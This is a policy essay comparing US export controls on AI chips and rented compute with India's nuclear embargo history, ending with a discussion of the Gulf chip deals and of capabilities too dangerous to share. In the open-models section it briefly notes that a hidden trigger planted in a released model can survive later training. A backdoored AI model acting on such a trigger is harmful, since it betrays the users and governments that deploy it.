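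In February 2026 India and the United States announced an interim trade agreement that mentioned increasing trade in AI chips. Manish Rawat, an analyst at TechInsights, told Business Today that the agreement suggested "policy stability, not a legally binding commitment". The magazine said India faced no restrictions on buying advanced chips.

Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits* is gloomier. It says that the American licensing office lost a fifth of its staff in a year, that approvals which once took weeks now take months, and that Indian firms are "starving for compute". *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, also criticizes dysfunction at the licensing office.

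The delays are probably real for goods that need a licence, which matters for defence projects, but ordinary Indian purchases of AI chips do not need one. The claim of starvation also conflicts with *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 report by the American research firm Rhodium Group, which found that India's computing capacity was badly underused even at subsidised prices. Indian buyers may have more trouble with Nvidia's own checks. *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) described a reported whitelist of approved customers in parts of Asia, which analysts expected to slow some Indian purchases, especially by startups, but not block them.

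India might still resent the comparison with China. In six months, the United States approved more than 17 times as many chips for China as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed India in three years, though the chips were not all the same type.

### Should India build its own AI anyway?

The history of Tarapur is an argument for following India's path. The United States had agreed to supply the reactors with fuel until 1993 but stopped in the early 1980s. In June 2026 India asked American officials about an AI "kill switch". S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's information technology ministry, said they had assured India that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). This spoken assurance is weaker than the Tarapur contract, which did not prevent the fuel cutoff.

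India has started to build some of its own AI. By early 2026 a government programme, the IndiaAI Mission, had secured about 38,000 AI chips. Sarvam AI, an Indian company, used some of the mission's computing to train a model from scratch and released it in March. The model has 105 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and handles the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. It is smaller than the leading models. Just Security says that Indian firms are also writing software that can run on any company's chips, including older ones.

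The Takshashila Institution rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons because it leads governments to think they must develop AI first and then deny it to others. It treats AI instead as a general-purpose technology and calls complete self-sufficiency "neither achievable nor desirable". It argues that India needs models under its own control only for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, and can adapt openly released models for those uses. The Rhodium Group's finding that India has struggled to build frontier models from scratch supports this more modest aim.

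India's nuclear record supports it too, since India made its own PHWRs but went on buying Tarapur's fuel and the Kudankulam reactors abroad.

### What could play the part of heavy water?

The hardest step in AI is making the chips. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that China can't buy. As a result, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, according to the Takshashila Institution, while Taiwan's TSMC has moved to 3 nanometres and beyond.

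A country can try to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. If each chip does a third of the work, the country needs three times as many, plus the electricity, cooling and networking to run them together. China has abundant electricity, which makes this feasible. India would find it harder. Its data centres had a total capacity of about 1.5 GW in early 2026, roughly a tenth of America's or China's. The Rhodium Group reports that India wasted 11% of its solar output in the second quarter of 2026 because the grid couldn't carry it.

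A more basic difference from heavy water is also that older chips still require a chip factory, though a less advanced one, while a PHWR never needs an enrichment plant. Most countries don't have a chip factory. India had one commercial chip factory under construction in April 2026. It has many chip designers and could ask a foreign factory to make their designs, but a country under American controls would struggle to do the same. The November rule leaves designers in restricted countries with fewer ways to show a foreign factory that it is allowed to make their chips.

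More efficient training is closer to heavy water, because it reduces the need for the scarce input. Chinese developers have used "mixture-of-experts" designs, in which only part of a model runs for each piece of text, and have found ways for models to process long passages with less computation. But a competitor with more chips can use the same methods once they are known. This matters if the country wants to lead in AI, but much less if it only wants a useful system. A PHWR supplies the same electricity however good other countries' reactors become, so India did not have to match them.

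Openly released models have no close equivalent in nuclear power. The developer publishes the model's finished parameters, called weights, and anyone can download and adapt them. No supplier can take them back, just as Canada couldn't take back the drawings and experience that India had gained at Rajasthan. A country can therefore skip training, the step that needs the largest clusters, though it still needs chips to run the model.

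Most of the best open models are Chinese, so India might come to depend on China instead. Just Security says that India has no desire to turn to Chinese models, while the Rhodium Group says they are attractive for India's own AI development. The Takshashila Institution favours using them in business but warns that a trigger hidden in a model can survive later training. Developers can also stop releasing new models openly.

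The last substitute is renting computing power abroad. A Chinese company can train a model in a Malaysian data centre without importing any chips. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation calls this a key pathway for Chinese laboratories. In October the Rhodium Group expected Chinese developers to want India's spare capacity too, as long as American rules still allowed them to use it.

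Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap by requiring a licence for data centres that give companies from embargoed countries more computing than about 760 H100s provide. That is far less than a frontier model needs. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. A foreign government can now cut off rented computing while the user still depends on it, so it is more like Tarapur's enriched fuel than like heavy water.

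Smuggling is another parallel. India's nuclear programme got heavy water through a German broker in the 1980s. According to Singal, American prosecutors reportedly charged three employees of the server maker Supermicro in 2026 with helping to smuggle Nvidia-powered servers to China through South-East Asia. Heavy water was easier to use secretly than AI servers, because it needs no software updates and one delivery can last a reactor for decades.

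### How far behind is China?

China is well behind in making chips but only a little behind in AI models. The Takshashila Institution thinks American export controls may have gained the United States two to three years in the most advanced chip manufacturing. China also struggles to make enough chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Huawei has probably increased production since, but in the six months to May 2026 the United States approved more than four times Kessler's figure in American chips for China.

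AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both estimates exclude the stronger models that leading American companies have not released, so the real gap is probably larger.

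The Takshashila Institution concludes that "deny chips, deny AI" no longer works, because Chinese companies have made up for weaker chips with cheap power, better algorithms and large engineering teams. The results support much of this, but the conclusion is too strong. Chinese laboratories rent computing abroad, which they would have little reason to do if they had enough at home, and the institution accepts that some are short of it.

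Chinese models also don't show what a country can do using only its own chips, because their developers could buy A100s until 2022 and H20s for part of 2025, and have rented American chips in other countries. India's reactors weren't built with domestic resources alone either, since the programme relied on engineers trained abroad and some imported parts and heavy water.

China also started with advantages that few countries under American controls have. Takshashila says China has about half of the world's AI researchers. Huawei alone spent 192 billion yuan (about $27 billion) on research and development in 2025. Iran, Cuba and North Korea have nothing comparable, so they will probably have to rely on models that others release.

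### What does a two-year delay cost?

The embargo delayed Madras 1 by a few years, and India lost the electricity the reactor would have produced in that time. But once the reactor worked, it was about as useful as if it had opened on schedule, because reactor technology had changed little in the meantime.

AI changes much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models' "time horizons" on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how many hours it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. At the reported rate, time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years (6.7 doublings), so a country two years behind would have models that could complete tasks only about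 a hundredth as long.

The table applies this to a leading model with a time horizon of 27 hours, the top of METR's range for public models.

| Delay | Leader's advantage | Time horizon of the delayed country's models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |
| 1 year | 10 times | 2.7 hours |
| 2 years | 102 times | 16 minutes |
| 3 years | 1,024 times | 1.6 minutes |

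The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025. An increase to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, a two-year delay would make a fiftyfold difference. METR now uses harder tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Neither measures economic value, since much useful work consists of short tasks.

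The bigger problem with applying the hundredfold figure to most countries is that they can download recent models. If Raschka's three-month estimate is right, a country that had never trained a model could download one with more than half the leader's time horizon. It would need enough chips to run the model, and would probably run fewer copies at once than the leader. A country that used only models it had trained itself, with two-year-old methods and equipment, would be far worse off.

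The table also shows that if developers stopped releasing their best models, a country that relied on them would fall a further tenfold behind in a year, unless it could improve the models itself. Withholding uranium from India could leave its reactors short of fuel but could not make them obsolete.

### Uranium keeps and chips age

A ten-year stockpile of uranium for India's PHWRs would cost roughly $2.6 billion, and the uranium would be as useful at the end of the ten years as at the start. Heavy water also keeps, apart from small losses through leaks.

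A stockpile of chips would lose much of its value as newer chips came out. India's chip imports currently cost about $2 billion a year, so ten years' supply would cost about $20 billion even if demand stayed the same, and by the tenth year much faster chips would be available. The A100, which China could no longer buy after October 2022, has about a third of the performance of its successor, the H100, on the measure that American export rules use. Nvidia has released several faster chips since then.

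Even so, a chip embargo would take time to have a serious effect. A reactor uses up its fuel, but a chip keeps working for years after its supplier stops selling. In that respect chips resemble the heavy water in a PHWR, which India needed mainly to start new reactors. An embargo would stop a country from expanding its computing capacity and gradually leave it with outdated equipment. The country could much sooner lose access to rented computing or to a model that runs on a foreign company's servers.

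The weights of a downloaded model are easy to store and never wear out. A country worried about a cut-off could keep copies of the best open models and enough chips to run them. These models would fall behind the leading ones but could still do everything they did on the day of the cut-off, which may be enough for a hospital or tax office.

### Do controls slow rivals or build them?

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The reasoning behind the controls is that computing power determines how capable a country's AI becomes, so withholding chips preserves the American lead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, replies that China has enough energy, talent and computing to build competitive AI anyway. He thinks the United States is giving up its chip business in China to protect its AI models.

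The Takshashila Institution adds that when Chinese companies can't rely on American chips, they put more effort into developing their own. Better Chinese chips then encourage further investment and take sales from American companies, which are left with less to spend on research.

India's case partly supports both sides. Losing suppliers delayed its reactors but also made its engineers learn skills sooner. However, India had planned to be self-reliant long before 1974. China's plans don't seem to depend entirely on American policy either, since Beijing told its companies to refuse the H20 just after the United States allowed its sale again. Selling China more chips might therefore slow its shift to domestic chips without ending it.

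The value of a delay also depends on what the supplier wants. The nuclear suppliers hoped to keep India from having nuclear weapons at all, so a delay of a few years was not much of a success. If the United States only wants to stay ahead while it works on AI safety or cyber defences, even six months could be useful, because by METR's figures a model six months ahead can complete tasks roughly three times as long. After four years of controls the lead in public models is only a few months, but nobody knows what it would be without the controls, and China might have caught up or moved ahead.

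The Takshashila Institution thinks India should be wary of supporting export controls on AI chips, because if they succeeded, India would have only one source of advanced AI and little bargaining power. It admits that Chinese technology brings security risks, and would have India keep out Huawei's chips but use Chinese open models. The Tarapur nuclear plant kept running because India could change suppliers, which supports the argument for having several.

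## Could a country be let into an AI supply system on India's terms?

A country could meet some of India's terms for computing, because suppliers can count chips and a buyer can copy their export controls. It probably couldn't meet the most important one, which is to keep civilian and military work separate. Nobody can yet do that reliably for computing, because one data centre can handle both and a trained model is a file that people can copy. The United States has already let several Gulf states buy large numbers of advanced chips, on terms quite unlike India's. It lets the armed forces of the United Arab Emirates have the chips, but it expects the country's leading AI company to become American or reapply for approval.

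### What the Gulf states agreed to

The agreements began with President Donald Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That is more than three times the combined capacity of India's data centres in early 2026. G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, would lead a consortium with American partners and start with a 1 GW data centre.

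That November the United States approved the first large sales. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that Humain had said earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered about 6% of the number it wanted.

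In July 2026 the United States went much further for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the buyers that no longer need licences for AI chips there:

- government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries;
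- G42 and a second UAE company, Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the American government decides otherwise.

If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by that date, they must apply again. India would hardly have accepted such a condition for its state nuclear power company.

Qatar reached its agreement with the United States on 23 November 2026. The United States will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). American companies will operate the data centres that hold two-thirds of the chips, and Qatar's national AI company may have the rest. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and the department says its earlier deals in the region have similar conditions.

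So far the Gulf states have received much less than these announcements suggest. In December, Nagraj reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) that the first two buildings of G42's campus were complete, with 200 MW of capacity, or 4% of the planned total. The plan may also change. Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) that the war with Iran had led the UAE to rethink how and where to build.

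In Saudi Arabia, systems using chips from Nvidia's American rival AMD were serving Humain's customers by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain also plans to install about 27,000 Nvidia chips, starting in late 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027. They would need up to 84 MW, of which an unnamed American customer will take 50 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At that ratio of about 3 kW a chip, the UAE's 200 MW could power some 64,000 chips, though a finished building may not have its chips yet.

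### India's terms, applied to computing

| Term of the Indian bargain | Nearest equivalent in computing | Can anyone check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate civilian and military plants | List some data centres as civilian | The buildings, but hardly the use of their chips and models |
| Inspect the civilian plants | Count chips, visit sites, examine customer records | Partly |
| Assure the fuel supply | Guarantee chips, spare parts and software updates | Yes, but a breach shows only when supplies stop |
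| Match suppliers' export controls | License resales of chips and foreign customers who rent them | Mostly |
| Withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology | Withhold chipmaking tools and the most capable models | Tools mostly; models only if someone publishes them |
| Refrain from nuclear tests | Refrain from training runs above an agreed size | Not from outside the data centre |

### Separation is the hardest term

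Switching a power reactor to weapons work takes time and involves material that inspectors can measure, but a data centre can switch from weather forecasting to missile design as soon as one job ends, with no visible change to the chips.

A trained model is even harder to control than the data centre that produced it. At two bytes for each of its 105 billion parameters, Sarvam's model would take up 210 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If a civilian data centre trained such a model, the armed forces could have a copy the same day. Inventory checks, which reveal missing plutonium, would not detect the copying because the original model would still be in place.

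Separating civilian from military computing would also not solve the problem that physicists raised about India's uranium, because chips imported for civilian work would free a country's other chips for its armed forces. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so the armed forces might need only a fairly small cluster.

A supplier could avoid some of this by keeping the model on its own servers and letting the other country use it only by sending requests. The country would never hold the weights, so it could not copy them. This is more like selling electricity than a reactor. The arrangement also lets the supplier cut off service at any moment, which is what India wanted to prevent after losing its fuel supply for Tarapur.

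The United States has not tried to impose this kind of separation on the UAE. Rules against certain end uses still apply, but the July exemption depends mainly on who the buyer is. The November 2026 rule on remote access also depends on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, which is much easier to check than what the customer is computing. Judging the buyer rather than the use works for a partner whose military the United States is happy to help, but it would do little for a country in India's position in 2008, when several suppliers disliked its weapons programme.

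### What inspectors could see

Counting chips is easier than accounting for nuclear material. Nvidia builds its GB300 systems in racks of 72 chips, so 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks. Inspectors could check the serial numbers and get an exact total, which they never can with nuclear powders and liquids. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would also require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location.

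But counting chips shows only where they are. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what they had been used to train. Chips would save occasional snapshots of a model, the developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check that the snapshots matched the record. The method would need trustworthy hardware and the developer's co-operation. It could reveal an undeclared training run, but would show little about how people later used the model. Inspecting a commercial data centre this closely would also expose its customers' secrets, and many of those customers might be foreign.

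Data centres also pose a problem that reactors never did, because a customer abroad can use one without moving a chip, whereas nobody could run the Narora reactors from another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipments. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit on computing for Chinese and other restricted customers applies across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the work over several sites. The limit also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips.

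The rule relies heavily on companies investigating their own customers, and American officials suspect that these companies have sometimes failed to stop diversion. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

India accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not sell reactors. For AI chips in the Gulf, the US Bureau of Industry and Security both licenses the chips and monitors the buyers, and it keeps an export control officer in the UAE. A government that distrusts Washington would find this harder to accept than inspection by an international body, but no such body now inspects data centres.

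### Assured supply, export controls and technology

An Indian-style guarantee would have to cover new generations of chips, since stockpiled chips soon go out of date. The Gulf agreements offer much less. They set ceilings on sales, and G42's approval lapses after nine months. The United States could promise to find India other fuel suppliers, but it could not easily make the same promise for chips. Saudi Arabia has Nvidia and AMD as suppliers, but both are American companies that need permission from the US government.

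The Gulf governments also depend on Nvidia's plans. After Jensen Huang briefly resigned as its chief executive in November 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honour its contracts but watch more closely how buyers used the chips.

Of India's terms, matching export controls transfers best to AI chips. A country can pass a law, train customs officers and prosecute smugglers, and other governments can see whether it does. The Federal Register gives the UAE's own controls on sensitive trade as one reason for its better treatment. By contrast, the United States imposed new licence requirements on Malaysia and four other countries because, in a phrase Johnson quotes, it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would send chips elsewhere.

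A country copying these controls would have to license rented computing as well as shipments. It would also be promising to follow rules that one government often rewrites. India promised to follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) without a vote on them, but dozens of governments must agree before those guidelines change.

The promise not to pass on sensitive technology is realistic for chipmaking machines, which are huge, expensive and need their makers' engineers. It is much weaker for models. If a company publishes a model's weights, the release is public but can't be undone. If it quietly gives them to one friendly government, nobody else may find out. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule abolished the export-control category for model weights that the Biden administration had created. It would be awkward for the United States to ask another country to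 restrict exports that American law no longer lists.

### AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test

India's pledge not to test nuclear weapons was easy to monitor, because seismometers around the world can detect an underground nuclear explosion. Keeping the pledge also did not reduce India's electricity supply. The most likely substitute in AI, a ban on training runs above a certain size, would be harder to monitor and would limit civilian AI development.

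The abolished category for model weights covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which is a rough guide to where a threshold might be set. A GB300 can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 35,000 of them would do 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 17 days. Each of the first two Gulf allocations was therefore large enough to reach the threshold within three weeks. Outsiders could see that the data centre was using a lot of electricity, but they couldn't tell from this whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions, because both use about the same amount.

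A limit on size would also mean less as developers learned to get better results from the same computing. India could have all the benefits of nuclear power without exploding a nuclear device, but a country that wants frontier compute usually wants it partly to train advanced models, which the limit would restrict. Such a country might more readily agree to let outside evaluators examine its most capable models before release. This would be useful, but it would depend on the country declaring all of them.

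### One government instead of forty-five

India needed the consent of all 45 members of the NSG for nuclear trade. For AI chips in the UAE, the American commerce secretary decides whether to approve a company after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The July rule allows 30 days for this. Hancock reports that Congress has little direct say because the executive branch grants export licences.

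Access to AI chips is quicker to get and easier to lose because it depends on one government. India had to win over Austria, Ireland and New Zealand to get its nuclear exemption, but no single government could then take it away, and India could buy uranium from several countries. The UAE needed only US approval to buy AI chips, and the US can withdraw that approval on its own.

Several bills in Congress would tighten this system without making it international. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block some chip sales. The MATCH Act would press allied governments to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. That would come closer to a common policy, but the United States would still set it. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains that India has joined, does not give its members a vote on exports.

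The Wassenaar Arrangement already co-ordinates controls on dual-use goods, but it decides by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could block any measure aimed at itself or China. A new group could be much smaller, because the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control most of the hardest steps in making advanced chips. The group would be of little use without Taiwan, but including Taiwan would be diplomatically difficult because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

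In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a broader arrangement called Chips for Peace. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and co-ordinate their export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. This would give a country outside the group a reason to accept its rules. But it would also require the United States to share decisions it now makes alone, and the Gulf agreements suggest that the United States values bargaining with each country separately.

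### Does exclusion reward the countries that defy it?

Suppose suppliers refuse a technology to countries that reject their rules, and one of those countries builds it anyway. Refusal no longer prevents much, and it loses the suppliers sales and influence, so they make an exception. Other governments then learn that the way to get access is to build first and negotiate later. If this is right, each exception encourages the behaviour that exclusion was meant to prevent.

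India fits part of this argument. The 2005 joint statement justified treating India better partly by its advanced nuclear technology, some of which India had developed in defiance of the suppliers. But India waited 34 years for its exemption, and few countries have its size or its strategic value to the United States. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and none got an exemption. A government studying all four cases would conclude that building a bomb does not get a country into the nuclear market unless powerful governments want it there for other reasons.

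In AI, those other reasons have been enough by themselves. The UAE got advanced American chips without first having to build its own. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) links the July rule to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Israel, which never got an Indian-style nuclear exemption, has no such trouble getting chips. Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 there by 2030, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

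China is the best evidence for the incentive problem. It has gone furthest in making its own AI chips, and according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026), the United States has since approved large sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Iran and Cuba have built nothing comparable and have had no such relief. But China is also an enormous market, so its chip industry may not have been the deciding factor. The speed of AI also makes India's strategy less attractive to other countries, because an exception that arrived after even five years would come too late to make up for the models they could not train in the meantime.

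### Criteria, early access or no exceptions

One remedy is to publish the conditions for access in advance, so that a government knows it can qualify by behaving well. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the United States to publish the security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain. The July rule does this only in part. It sets out how companies in the UAE can apply and requires officials to consider their compliance record, but officials may also weigh American foreign policy interests case by case, so no applicant can know what will be enough.

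Nuclear suppliers avoided general criteria because these might have admitted countries they wanted to keep out. Chip suppliers would take a smaller risk by adopting such criteria, because they could stop selling to a country that no longer met them. That country would need new chips within a few years, whereas a reactor lasts for decades.

Suppliers could also offer a country access early, before it has invested in its own industry or turned to another supplier. The Gulf agreements can be defended on this ground. One objection is that Canada's gift of the CIRUS reactor helped India start a weapons programme that later exclusion failed to stop. Rented computing and hosted models are safer to offer early, because the supplier can withdraw them and the user keeps less, but a country that fears a cut-off will find them less reassuring for the same reason.

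Suppliers could also refuse all exceptions. That would remove the reward for defiance, but only if governments believed the refusal would last. The United States would find it hard to convince them, because it has changed its chip rules repeatedly since January 2025 and made special arrangements with three Gulf states. Refusal would also push some countries towards Chinese chips and models.

### Capabilities too dangerous to share

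Some AI systems may be unsuitable for any such bargain. If a model could give a small group serious help in making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid, one leak could be enough for a disaster. Each additional country that held the weights would create more places to steal them from, and inspectors would at best discover the theft afterwards. Nuclear suppliers made a similar distinction. They were willing to sell India reactors and fuel, but none offered a bomb design, and most did not want to sell enrichment plants either.

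But defenders may need the same systems. A country without access to the best models for finding software flaws would be more exposed to attackers who had them, and would have to trust the governments and companies that controlled them. Withholding a model may also delay access only briefly. If openly released models are only three to seven months behind the best public ones, most countries will be able to download something similar within a year.

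A delay of a few months can still matter if developers use it to fix vulnerable software or prepare vaccines. This is a reason to withhold the weights of a few especially dangerous models for a limited time, while giving other countries supervised access for defence. It doesn't justify keeping most countries from advanced chips indefinitely, because hospitals and tax offices run their models on the same chips, and the danger depends on which model is run.
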